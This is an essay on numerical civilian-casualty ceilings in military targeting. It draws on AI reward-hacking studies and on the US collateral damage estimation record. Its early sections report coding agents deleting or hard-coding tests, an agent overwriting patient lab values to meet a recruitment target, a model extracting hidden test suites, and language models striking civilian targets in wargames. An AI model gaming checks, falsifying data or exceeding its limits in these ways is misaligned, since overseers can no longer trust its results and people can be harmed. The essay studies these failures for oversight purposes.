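Programmers check code with tests, short programs that run the code and report whether it gives the expected results. Developers often train and grade coding agents (language models that write and run code) by whether the tests pass. A passed test stands in for working code, much as a low estimate stands in for few deaths.

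The 2025 benchmark ImpossibleBench, as *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes it, gives an agent a coding task with conflicting tests, so no honest solution can pass them all. The right response is to report the conflict and stop. Models often deleted the failing test or hard-coded the program to satisfy it, despite explicit instructions not to. *Breaking Bad* also tracked a signal inside the models that is associated with a task going badly. The signal built up before a hack and peaked in the turn after the first edit to a test. A harm ceiling could put a planner in the same position as these models if every plan that achieves the commander's goal exceeds the limit.

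Models vary greatly in how often they behave this way. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 also tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder variants. R1-Zero is a version of DeepSeek-V3 tuned with reinforcement learning, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares its 13.9% rate with 0.6% for V3. This difference would be expected if training on a score also teaches a model to look for shortcuts, but the comparison covers only one model family, and the survey calls it only suggestive.

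Unclear tasks make gaming more common. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents, which hard-coded test answers on 0% to 2.1% of unambiguous problems and 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones. The rates for ambiguous problems are all multiples of one-ninth, so that set may have been small. A planner could similarly exploit loosely defined terms in a harm limit, such as "one attack" or "command post", even though the ceiling itself is a clear number.

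It can also be hard to say what counts as a hack. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty tasks, three times each, and recorded suspect behavior on eighteen of the tasks. More models tended to make attempts on the harder tasks. In one task, repairing a broken build system, the suspect behavior was inspecting the system's configuration. The study classifies this as ordinary engineering because the repair required it. A military auditor would have the same difficulty judging a planner that changes the aim point and brings the estimate below the ceiling.

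A fixed proportionality limit sometimes requires a system not to act, and coding agents have done badly at following rules of that kind. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI. When a rule required them to refuse the task or hand it to a person, none complied in any unaided run. Usually they had not read the rule, since they opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But even when given the prohibition word for word, three agents refused 0% of the time and the fourth, GPT-5.5, only 10%.

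These agents ignored a rule rather than gaming it. Separate software that blocks every plan above the ceiling, as Arkin's governor would, could prevent that. The planner could then raise its score only with plans that pass the check, including any that game the rule.

### Agents under pressure to hit a target

The closest parallel to a harm ceiling comes from a simulated clinical trial. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, told an AI agent to recruit patients and invite only those who genuinely met the medical criteria. A screening script admitted patients with a lab result of 10.0 or lower. The task required at least 50 invitations a day, but only 30 patients qualified. Another 25 had a result of 10.5. The agent, which ran on the model MiniMax-M2.7, had no evidence that those 25 results were wrong, but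 it described them as probable data-entry errors and overwrote them with values between 5.1 and 7.5, which would let all 25 patients pass the screen.

The agent changed the data instead of the cut-off. A targeting agent with a ceiling of ten deaths and write access to the occupancy records could do the same, editing the records to bring an attack with an estimate of 10.5 deaths under the ceiling. Its explanation might even resemble the one planners give for a legitimate correction when they learn that residents have left.

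The benchmark contains 40 such scenarios, each with a performance target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has two versions that differ only in whether the user orders the agent to achieve the result or just says that a good result matters. Four language models judged each run for intentional violations, and no model's judgment counted towards its own score. The twelve models tested had violation rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2%. Most of the models violated constraints in at least a quarter of their runs.

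Models often violated the constraint without a direct order. They violated it under both the direct order and the softer wording in 109 pairs, only under the direct order in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30. Small changes in context also affected how often models committed violations. They did so in 66.7% of runs when checking statistical results for a journal submission, but in 4.5% of runs on a nearly identical task for a grant renewal.

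When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the eleven that had committed violations recognized at least 82% of their violations as unethical. A model can therefore commit a violation that it is able to recognize. This limits what the military can learn from tests of legal knowledge or refusal. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), for example, gave eight models prompts that openly asked for violations of the law of war, but a model can game a rule when no one has made such a request.

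Newer models are not reliably better. Violation rates fell in five of nine product families and rose in four, for example from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. These figures do not predict how often agents misbehave in real use, because the scenarios are synthetic, some contain deliberate loopholes, and no human checked the judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 40 scenarios, but that result is statistically compatible with a violation rate of almost 9%.

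### Why a limit on average harm permits disasters

In the clinical trial, the agent broke an instruction in order to pass a numerical test. Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into the training itself. The agent receives a reward for doing its task and a cost for doing harm. If R is the total reward in an episode, meaning one complete run of the task, and C is the total cost, the standard problem is

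maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E means the average over many episodes and d is the cost budget. This has the same form as maximizing military advantage under a harm ceiling, except that the limit applies to an average over episodes instead of to each attack.

A common training method turns the limit into a penalty. The agent maximizes

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

and the software raises the multiplier λ when the average cost is over budget. Because the penalty depends only on the average, a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 100 counts exactly as much as a certain cost of 10.

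*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent that incurs no safety penalty in 90 episodes and a penalty of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average penalty is 10, well within a limit of 25, although one episode in ten reaches four times that limit. Similarly, a designer might train a targeting system to average no more than ten civilian deaths per strike. A system that kills nobody in 99 strikes and 900 people in the hundredth would meet this limit, because the harmless strikes bring the average down to nine. A ceiling on each attack would block the hundredth strike if the planner's estimate were 900 deaths, but not if the estimate were an average that included a small chance of 900 deaths.

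Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks in which simulated robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They did not test every algorithm on every task. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes with a cost budget of 25. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

Most of those agents were also over budget on average, so they don't show how an average within budget can hide bad episodes. The clearest example of that is an algorithm called Constrained Policy Optimization, whose cost averaged 19 overall but 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. It also earned a reward of only 2.9 on a task where the best algorithms earned about 25. The measured evidence for a compliant average with a dangerous tail therefore comes from one algorithm on one task, with three training runs, though the mathematical point doesn't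 depend on it.

Stricter limits did not solve the problem in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including telling the agent how much of its budget remained and penalizing it according to its worst recent episodes. The agents stopped earning reward before their worst episodes came within budget. In two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst episodes within budget while the agents still earned reward. The results probably differed because the runners could often be both safe and successful, while the navigating robots rarely could. If the same holds for targeting, a limit on worst cases might work for attacks on isolated sites but leave a system in a crowded city with almost no useful actions.

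The same number can set several different safety limits. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) distinguishes limits that an agent must never exceed, limits it must meet on average, limits it may exceed only with a small probability, and limits on the average over the worst cases. An engineer told to allow "no more than ten deaths" has to pick one, and the usual choice in the field is the average.

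### How gaming spoils the measurement of a system

An army would want to measure a targeting system's performance before using it, but gaming makes this harder. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

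METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On METR's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated. On one task, it packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

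The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not think any of these three ways of scoring the attempts gives a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that reveal the most about a strong model.

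A test of a targeting planner would run into the same problem. Suppose that in 100 scenarios a planner finds a properly compliant attack in 60, gets under the ceiling by gaming the estimate in 25, and fails in 15. Its success rate is 60% if the gamed passes count as failures and 85% if they count as successes. Discarding them gives 60 out of 75, or 80%, but probably removes the crowded sites where compliance is hardest. The 60% and 80% figures assume that the testers noticed every gamed pass. If they noticed none, they would report 85% whichever method they used.

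### Military simulations

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put language models in charge of fictional nations in an air conflict. He ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, one model controlled all six nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a catalogue of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds of strike were against military targets, five against dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five against civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

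Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian strike a fixed casualty value, taken from the average death toll of three historical attacks. The values run from 5 for a bridge to 30 for a railway station, and from 64 for a commercial airport to 221 for a residential city.

| Model | Runs with any civilian-target strike | Civilian-target strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 |
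|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Across all three models, the mean casualty value per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 20.5 in the middle turns and 27.7 in the late turns. The choice of model mattered more than the region. Strikes on civilian targets were a small share of the actions in each run, which could reach 252 (six nations taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns), but a strike aimed at a hospital is unlawful however rare such strikes are.

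The rising casualty value is harder to interpret. It mixes attacks on civilians, which the law forbids outright, with attacks on dual-use sites, where proportionality may apply. If nine strikes on power stations have a value of 10 each, adding one strike on a residential city raises the average from 10 to 31.1. The increase could therefore come from a few more attacks on civilian targets, without any greater tolerance for incidental harm. Drinkall found that strikes on civilian targets did become more frequent later in the simulations. He also cautions that the casualty values are useful only for comparing models, and that the catalogue may have encouraged aggression because half its actions are strikes.

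The simulation imposed no harm ceiling, so the models had no limit to game. They could not have gamed the harm estimate either, because it depended only on the type of target, regardless of the time of day or the bomb used. All three models have since been superseded. The results show how much harm those models tolerated in this setting, which bears on whether a planner would use all the harm a ceiling allows, but they do not show a planner getting around a ceiling.

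Newer military studies do not distinguish a model that misjudges the harm from one that finds a way to make the harm look acceptable. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with legal dilemmas that include human shields and proportionality. Small models built to run on limited hardware had violation rates approaching 70%, while the leading closed models had much lower rates. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendations respect, so it does not show which kind of failure led to a violation.

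Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. He studied escalation, not limits on civilian harm, but his results show how much a deadline can change a model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline. A planner that stays under a civilian-harm limit in a test without a deadline might behave differently when a target is about to leave.

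Some results are more reassuring. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), language models commanded defenders against intruding drones in airspace that also contained birds and civilian drones. GPT-6.1 Sol sent a defender after a bird or civilian drone in only 2 of the 361 decision rounds in which it saw one. But restraint also helped the model succeed, because a defender chasing a bird is not stopping an intruder. The result therefore doesn't show how the model would behave when restraint and success conflict, which is when a harm ceiling matters.

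Some proposed systems use written rules without numerical limits. The *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model ten written rules of engagement for a checkpoint. One rule limits the model to observing and reporting if it suspects that non-combatants are present. This rule has no numerical threshold that anyone could plan to stay just under, but a system could still avoid triggering it by not checking for non-combatants.

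### How far the results carry over to targeting

To game a ceiling, a planner needs only a score to raise, a limit on an estimate, and some influence over that estimate, even if just through its choice of plans. A targeting optimizer would have all three, and the clinical-trial agent shows that a language model can get around a numerical cut-off without being told to.

The main reason to doubt that these results apply to weapons is that the coding agents could often edit the tests, and the recruiting agent could edit patient records. Designers can keep a targeting planner from falsifying its casualty model, population data and target labels by denying it write access to them. The planner could still search for attacks whose casualties the model happens to underestimate. This requires no deception or write access, so it is the more likely kind of gaming in a carefully built weapon.

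Coding agents and targeting systems also differ in the feedback they get. A coding agent can learn within seconds whether its program passes, and developers can repeat this many thousands of times in training. Nobody could train a targeting system that way on real attacks. Developers would probably use a simulator and penalize the system for the casualties a model predicts. If the same model later checks whether attacks stay under the ceiling, the system will already have learned in training what that model misses.

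The violation rates in these experiments do not carry over to military use. They range from zero to well over half depending on the model and the task, and the journal and grant scenarios show how much they can change with the setting alone. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that static tests reveal little about military use, where an evaluation also has to cover the data, interface, operators, chain of command and pace of work. An attentive operator might catch a gamed plan that a benchmark would count as a success for the model, but an operator with seconds to decide would probably approve it. Their objection applies equally to a model that commits no violations in testing.

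The experiments therefore give good reason to expect that some learned planners would exploit a harm ceiling, but no basis for saying how often.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a learned targeting system games a harm ceiling, although the components for such an experiment exist. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023) trained a system to maximize the total value destroyed when assigning simulated weapons to targets. It nearly matched the results of a conventional optimizer and ran about a thousand times faster.

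An experimenter could add civilians to a simulation of this kind. The simulator would calculate the true expected toll of every attack, but the planner would receive only estimates from a separate casualty model with known flaws. That model might make random errors, lack fragmentation data for one munition and omit displaced families from its population map. The planner would choose the target, time, munition and aim point, and would earn reward for military advantage as long as the estimate stayed at or below ten deaths.

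The experiment would need to compare the trained planner with a planner that has no ceiling, a planner with a ceiling on the true toll, which is possible only in a simulation, and one that picks at random from the attacks that pass. The random picker is needed because a ceiling lets through underestimated attacks even when nobody is searching for them. Suppose approved attacks have an average estimate of 8 deaths in every group, but the true average is 9 for the random picker and 13 for the trained planner. The ceiling alone then accounts for one hidden death per attack, and the planner's search accounts for another four.

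The experimenter could then repair the flaws one at a time and retrain the planner after each repair. If the planner stops choosing a munition once the fragmentation data are complete, it had probably been exploiting the missing data. A separate measure would count the deaths that another available plan could have avoided while giving up almost no military advantage. It would detect a planner that bombs the ammunition store at noon instead of at night, even when the planner's estimates are accurate.

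A version with a language model could use paired instructions, as Li and colleagues did. One set would state only the number, and the other would also explain that the number exists to protect civilians. The experimenter could also vary the pressure to complete the mission and the model's access to the target labels. *EvalSafetyGap* lists what a sound report must include, such as how many independent runs were done, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behavior continues after the loophole is closed.

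A cluster of estimates just below ten would not prove gaming, because planners who take real precautions may also stop once they are under the limit. To distinguish gaming from real precautions, the experimenter would have to compare the estimates with the true expected tolls, which can be known in a simulator but not in the field.

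## American casualty limits in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria, 2003 to the present

American military staffs have planned air strikes under a non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) since at least 2003, and parts of their record are public. They used maps and tables, but like a targeting optimizer, they could greatly influence the casualty estimate.

### How the cut-off worked

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to the US armed forces, is the most detailed public account of these limits. The President or the Secretary of Defense sets the limit for an operation in its rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. If neither does, the regional commander may set one. Analysts estimate the civilian casualties of each planned strike. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the strike is classified as "CDE 5-High"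 (CDE stands for collateral damage estimation) and goes to a separate review for sensitive targets.

If the estimate is below the cut-off, a more junior commander can usually decide. That commander must still answer five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon? Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties will there be? Is the harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide? The cut-off determines only whether a higher commander must decide.

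The same procedure covered drones. *Manes Declaration Exhibits*, a court filing that includes Pentagon briefing slides on targeting, reproduces a letter in which a Defense Department lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones like those fired by other aircraft.

### The reported values

Rules of engagement are usually secret, so the known limits come from leaks, interviews and court disclosures. Drinkall cites limits of 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and 35 for Afghanistan in 2008, both from a 2014 study by the law professor Gregory McNeal. McNeal's sources were Soldz (2008) for the first and Priest and Arkin (2011) for the second. *Guest Post*, McNeal's earlier summary of his research for the website Lawfare, gives limits for about 2005 and 2010. In April 2016, Tom Vanden Brook reported in USA Today that the Pentagon had begun to accept up to ten probable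 civilian casualties in some areas in the campaign against Islamic State, with the limit varying by the target's value and location.

| Theatre and period | Reported value | Who decided above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Secretary of Defense or President | Drinkall, from McNeal's 2014 study |
| Iraq, about 2005 | 30 or more | Secretary of Defense or higher | McNeal |
| Afghanistan, 2008 | 35, for urban strikes | Up to the Secretary of Defense | Drinkall, from McNeal's 2014 study |
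| Afghanistan, about 2010 | 1 or more | Secretary of Defense or higher | McNeal |
| Iraq and Syria, 2016 | Up to 10 in some areas | Not reported | Vanden Brook |

If these reports are right, the casualty limit for Afghanistan fell from 35 to one in about two years while the law stayed the same. McNeal also cites reports that the Secretary of Defense later delegated the Afghan decisions to the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. Drinkall warns against treating such differences as signs of moral change, since each limit applies to a particular theatre, period and mission.

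The sources also differ on details that would matter close to the limit. In McNeal's account of Iraq, an estimate of exactly 30 goes to the Secretary of Defense, whereas under the 2015 instruction only an estimate above the cut-off does. The instruction refers to casualties, which can include the wounded, while Drinkall defines the NCV by deaths.

The Obama administration set a stricter test for strikes outside declared war zones. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of drone strikes in Pakistan, describes a requirement of near certainty that a strike would cause no civilian casualties. This resembles a cut-off of zero, but it limits the probability of civilian casualties rather than the expected number. Suppose a strike has a 40% chance of killing one civilian and otherwise harms none. The expected toll is 0.4, which a planner might round down to zero, but a 60% chance of harming no civilians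 is not near certainty. According to the study, earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions from the same casualty data about whether the policy reduced deaths in Pakistan.

### From a hazard radius to a casualty count

The estimate has five levels, and analysts stop at the first one that gives a low result. At each level, they look up the weapon's hazard radius in a table and draw it around the target. The radius allows for both aiming error and warhead effects. If the area contains no civilian buildings or other objects of concern, the result is low and the strike can go ahead under that level's conditions. Otherwise the result is high, and analysts move to the next level.

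1. Level 1 is an initial check.
2. Level 2 is a general check for precision-guided munitions.
3. Level 3 considers how planners would use a particular type of weapon, with separate tables for guided bombs, unguided bombs, and artillery and rockets.
4. Level 4 adds restrictions, such as a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the target building.
5. Level 5 estimates the number of civilian casualties, which the staff compare with the cut-off.

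Suppose the target is a weapons workshop and the nearest apartment block is 60 metres away. The hazard radius might be 300 metres at level 1, 200 at level 2 and 100 at level 3, so all three results are high. At level 4, a buried explosion might reduce the radius to 40 metres, so the result is low and the analysts don't count the people in the block. If the block were 30 metres away, they would have to go on to level 5. These distances are invented, since the military keeps the real tables on a restricted network.

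In outline, analysts at level 5 multiply the affected floor area by a population density and by the share of occupants they expect to be casualties. If 80 people are in the affected part of the block at night and the casualty share is a quarter, the estimate is 20 casualties. If only 30 are there during the day, it is 7.5. If the cut-off is ten, only the night strike needs higher approval.

Because casualties are counted last, a low result at an earlier level can leave some harm uncounted. At levels 1 to 3, the radius ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of serious wounds. If 30 people at a market just beyond that line each have a 9% chance, the expected number of seriously wounded is 2.7, but the staff record a low result and no casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff round the radii up, which gives some protection. Level 4 limits structural damage to nearby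 buildings to less than 1%, but according to the instruction, nobody had characterized the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although such debris had proved a significant hazard in operations.

### Changes that bring a strike under the number

The procedure includes reducing the estimate. At the third of the five questions, planners look for another weapon or method before anyone estimates casualties, which is close to what the duty of precaution requires. The test for each change is again whether it reduces expected harm as much as it reduces the estimate.

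**Munition.** In McNeal's example, a 1,000-pound bomb would kill everyone in the first two rooms of a building and nobody in the third. A 500-pound bomb might spare the people in the second room, which would be a real precaution. Replacing a bomb with a gunship's cannon is harder to judge. It may protect the neighbours because the shells carry less explosive. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff require no collateral damage estimate for direct-fire aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, although the law of war still applies to them. Without an estimate, the paperwork doesn't show whether the cannon is safer.

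A bomb fused to explode underground sends out fewer fragments but throws up debris, which the tables take into account. The tables are generally based on soft soil. If hard desert ground keeps the bomb from burying itself, the staff's estimate includes a reduction in harm that people nearby do not get. An air burst does less damage to buildings but sprays more fragments over anyone outside. At level 4 the Joint Chiefs highly recommend it for artillery and rockets, on the assumption that civilians will take cover indoors. During a harvest, when families are out in the fields, an air burst could lower the casualty estimate but cause more casualties.

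Most of a bomb's lethal effects travel forwards along its path, so a pilot can protect a house by approaching on a line that points away from it. But for guided bombs this heading is only a recommendation, and air defences may make it impractical. In that case the commander can change the plan, use other means, call off the attack, or accept a different heading. If the commander accepts a different heading and nobody revises the casualty estimate, the strike's approval still depends on a precaution that is no longer being taken.

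Moving the aim point can put a neighbouring house outside the hazard area, but the Joint Chiefs warn that it lowers the chance of destroying the target. If the first bomb fails and a second follows, the estimate for the first strike covers only part of the harm.

In the apartment block example, moving the strike from night to day cuts the casualty estimate from 20 to 7.5. The move is a precaution if residents leave in the morning. On a public holiday they may stay at home, and the lower figure would then reflect only the table's assumption that they had left. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to use current intelligence about people's daily routines where they have it, which would catch the error if somebody had been watching the building.

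**Choice of building.** Analysts usually base the radius on the nearest civilian structure. They may instead use a weaker building farther away, which gives a larger radius and often a higher casualty estimate. They may also calculate a separate area for each building, which takes longer. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that using the stronger building might produce a lower estimate, and require analysts to be consistent and tell the commander what they assumed. If a staff switches from the weaker building to the stronger one after the first estimate comes out too high, the estimate may fall even though the danger to civilians is the same.

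Schools, hospitals, homes and other protected places have codes in a targeting database. When a place loses its protection, staff add a second record with a code for its hostile function, and the command may strike the place while that code is in effect. If fighters have moved into a school, the new code is a correction, but any civilians still inside are still counted. If the evidence is weak, the code opens the school to attack without making anyone safer.

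### Harm outside the model

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction, the estimate excludes harm from weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, and harm to passers-by whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as people in cars. American investigators blamed a secondary explosion for most of the deaths in a March 2017 strike in Mosul. The method also depends on staff having identified the target correctly, and most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to a footnote in the instruction.

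McNeal's figures for Central Command support the same conclusion. Civilian casualties occurred in less than 1% of the pre-planned operations that followed the estimation method. Of those incidents, 70% came from a failure to identify the target correctly and 22% from weapon malfunctions. In the other 8%, or fewer than one in a thousand of these operations, a commander had knowingly accepted civilian casualties as proportionate.

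McNeal reads this as evidence that the method works, and it may be. If staff keep changing the plan until they expect no casualties, few commanders will have to accept any. But 92% of the incidents came from causes that the casualty estimate leaves out, so a cut-off based on that estimate leaves them out too. A strike on a family that analysts have mistaken for fighters can have an estimate of zero. The figures also depend on the military finding out about the deaths, and they count incidents, so a strike that killed twenty people counts the same as one that killed one.

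### An audit for bunching

If staff revise strikes until they pass, the final estimates should bunch just below the cut-off. The military does not routinely publish its pre-strike estimates, and there appear to be no public data to test this. In December 2021 The New York Times published more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties, but these cover only strikes that led to an allegation, so they cannot be used to work out how estimates were distributed across all strikes.

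An auditor with access to classified records would need every proposed strike, including those that commanders refused, abandoned or referred to superiors, and each version of its casualty estimate. Suppose the cut-off is ten and, judging by the rest of the distribution, the auditor expects about 40 strikes at each value from 9 to 13. The records instead show 160 strikes at 9 and 10 combined, where 80 were expected, and 40 at 11 to 13, where 120 were expected. Eighty strikes are missing above the cut-off, and 80 extra ones appear at or just below it. If the cut-off changed and the cluster moved with it, the auditor could rule out causes such as a preference for round figures or a common size of house.

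Real precautions can also produce bunching, so the auditor could give a second team the final plans and the original intelligence, but not the first estimates or the cut-off. For comparison, the team would also assess strikes estimated at 9 or 10 from the start. If the second team's average is 10 for the unrevised strikes and 13 for the revised ones, the revised estimates are too low by about three casualties per strike. If both averages are close to 10, the revisions probably reduced the harm about as much as they reduced the estimates.

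Because both teams may rely on the same population tables, investigators should also count the dead and injured on the ground after a random sample of strikes. Defense Daily reports an argument that the model should be corrected if it systematically underestimates casualties, and that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to strike. But a correction based on the average error might miss underestimates concentrated just below the cut-off, because the average could still be small. Staff could then go on revising plans under the corrected model.

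The audit would also need to look for strikes that no longer appear in the distribution at all. If 80 strikes are missing above the limit and there are only 30 extra just below it, staff may have cancelled the other 50, lowered their estimates much further, or moved them into a category that needs no formal estimate, such as self-defence.

### Talon Anvil and the self-defence label

The cut-off applied to planned strikes. McNeal explains that in Afghanistan from June 2009, all air-to-ground operations had to be pre-planned, except when troops needed emergency air support or a pilot acted in self-defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the estimation method does not limit a commander's right of self-defence, including when troops are in contact with the enemy. In urgent cases, an aircrew or a controller on the ground may make a quick spoken estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a "degraded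 mode" that increases the risk.

The exception is justified because a squad under fire may not survive the time it takes analysts to work through five levels and a general to consider the result. Calling a strike self-defence removes much of this advance review. The law still requires the commander to judge proportionality and take feasible precautions, but fewer precautions are feasible when there are two minutes to decide instead of two days.

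In late 2021 The New York Times published two investigations into how an American special operations task force had used this exception in Syria. The first, *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians in Syria*, by Philipps and Schmitt, cited an Air Force officer who had reviewed the task force's strikes and said that it was claiming self-defence for about 80% of them by late 2018. The second, *Civilian Deaths Mounted as Secret Unit Pounded ISIS*, by Philipps, Schmitt and Mazzetti, described Talon Anvil, a strike cell that chose targets around the clock between 2014 and 2019. People who had worked with the cell said that it got around rules meant to protect civilians and often justified strikes as self-defence, even when the targets were far from any fighting.

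If these accounts are accurate, the cell had less need to adjust its estimates. A planned strike with an estimate of 14 and a cut-off of ten needs a better plan or a senior officer's approval, but labelling the strike self-defence removes both requirements. Using the label is a legitimate correction to the rule when an enemy unit is about to fire on friendly troops and delay would get people killed, but it games the rule when the supposed threat is remote enough for the staff to complete the normal checks.

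The 80% figure alone does not show how many strikes were of the second kind. The task force supported Syrian partner forces fighting on the ground, and American rules allowed it to defend them. One would expect a high share of defensive strikes from either heavy fighting or misuse. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know how far each target was from the nearest friendly troops and how much time passed between the first sighting and the strike. If the crew had watched a target for six hours with no friendly troops nearby, it would be hard to believe that there was no time for a full estimate.

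Former personnel also told the Times that the cell sometimes had drone cameras turned away just before a strike, which would have left less evidence for later reviews. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who had seen classified casualty data for Syria, said civilians were dying there at ten times the rate he had tracked in similar operations in Afghanistan. The higher rate is consistent with misuse of the label, but the fighting in Syria may also have differed in ways that put more civilians at risk. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign during some of its heaviest fighting, denied that the deaths reflected indifference to civilians.

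The most detailed official response covered only one strike, the one examined in the first investigation. On 18 March 2019, American aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, the last Syrian town that Islamic State held. The task force had called in the strike as self-defence. The Defense Department ordered a review under General Michael Garrett, who reported in May 2022 that the ground commander had not violated the rules of engagement or the law of war. Garrett accepted that the military had mishandled its reporting of the strike, but found no deliberate attempt to hide the casualties. His findings do not show whether the task force used the self-defence label properly in its other strikes.

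### Counting military-age men

The number also depends on whom the military counts as a civilian. Citing several administration officials, Becker and Shane reported in *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (The New York Times, 2012) that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they had been innocent. The report was about how the administration counted the dead after counterterrorism drone strikes. In 2013 the White House denied that it treated every military-age man near a target as a combatant.

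The same assumption would have a large effect if planners made it before a strike. Suppose a house contains one known commander, seven other men, two women and three children. If the planners have no evidence about the seven men, they should count twelve civilians. If they classify all seven as combatants, the estimate falls to five and the strike passes a cut-off of ten, although the danger to the people in the house is the same. New intelligence that the men belong to the commander's unit would justify the lower figure, but their age and sex alone would not.

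If the military applies the assumption only when counting deaths after a strike, it can hide errors in the prediction. If the strike kills everyone in the house and the military records five civilian deaths, a prediction of five looks exactly right, and analysts checking the model would find no error to correct. McNeal's finding that fewer than 1% of planned operations caused civilian casualties could be too low for the same reason, though there is no evidence that Central Command counted this way for his figures.

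Garrett's findings on Baghuz show how much a civilian casualty count can depend on who is classified as a fighter. He concluded that the strike killed 52 enemy fighters (51 men and one child) and four civilians (one woman and three children). He counted none of the dead men as civilians. This may be accurate, since many men in the last Islamic State enclave were fighters, but outsiders cannot check it without the evidence for each person. The military had earlier said that about 80 people had died and that it could not determine the status of 60 of them.

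### The argument over cut-offs

The main argument for cut-offs is that they add a check the law does not require. The law lets a junior commander approve a strike that will kill civilians as long as the harm is not excessive. Under the Afghan rules of about 2010, a pre-planned strike with even one expected civilian casualty had to go to the Secretary of Defense. McNeal stresses that rules of engagement are binding and that breaking them can be a crime. He also reports that Air Force leaders told pilots they would not be punished for returning with all their bombs. By his account, civilian casualty incidents fell dramatically when one special operations command in Afghanistan restricted air strikes on compounds. That rule restricted a type of target, so it is better evidence for firm rules in general than for a numerical casualty limit.

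Defenders can also point out that commanders must judge proportionality separately from the cut-off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders not to treat the estimates as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and analysts must report their assumptions and uncertainties.

Dorsey doubts that this separation holds in practice. She sees the NCV as part of a longer trend towards deciding by numbers, in which civilians are treated as data points and commanders grow more distant from the people they may kill. She thinks judging proportionality is meant to be difficult because the stakes are so high, and that a formula that makes it easier removes some of the context the judgment depends on. She expects AI to make this worse by producing estimates faster than people can question them. Commanders who keep accepting such estimates may also lose the ability to judge for themselves.

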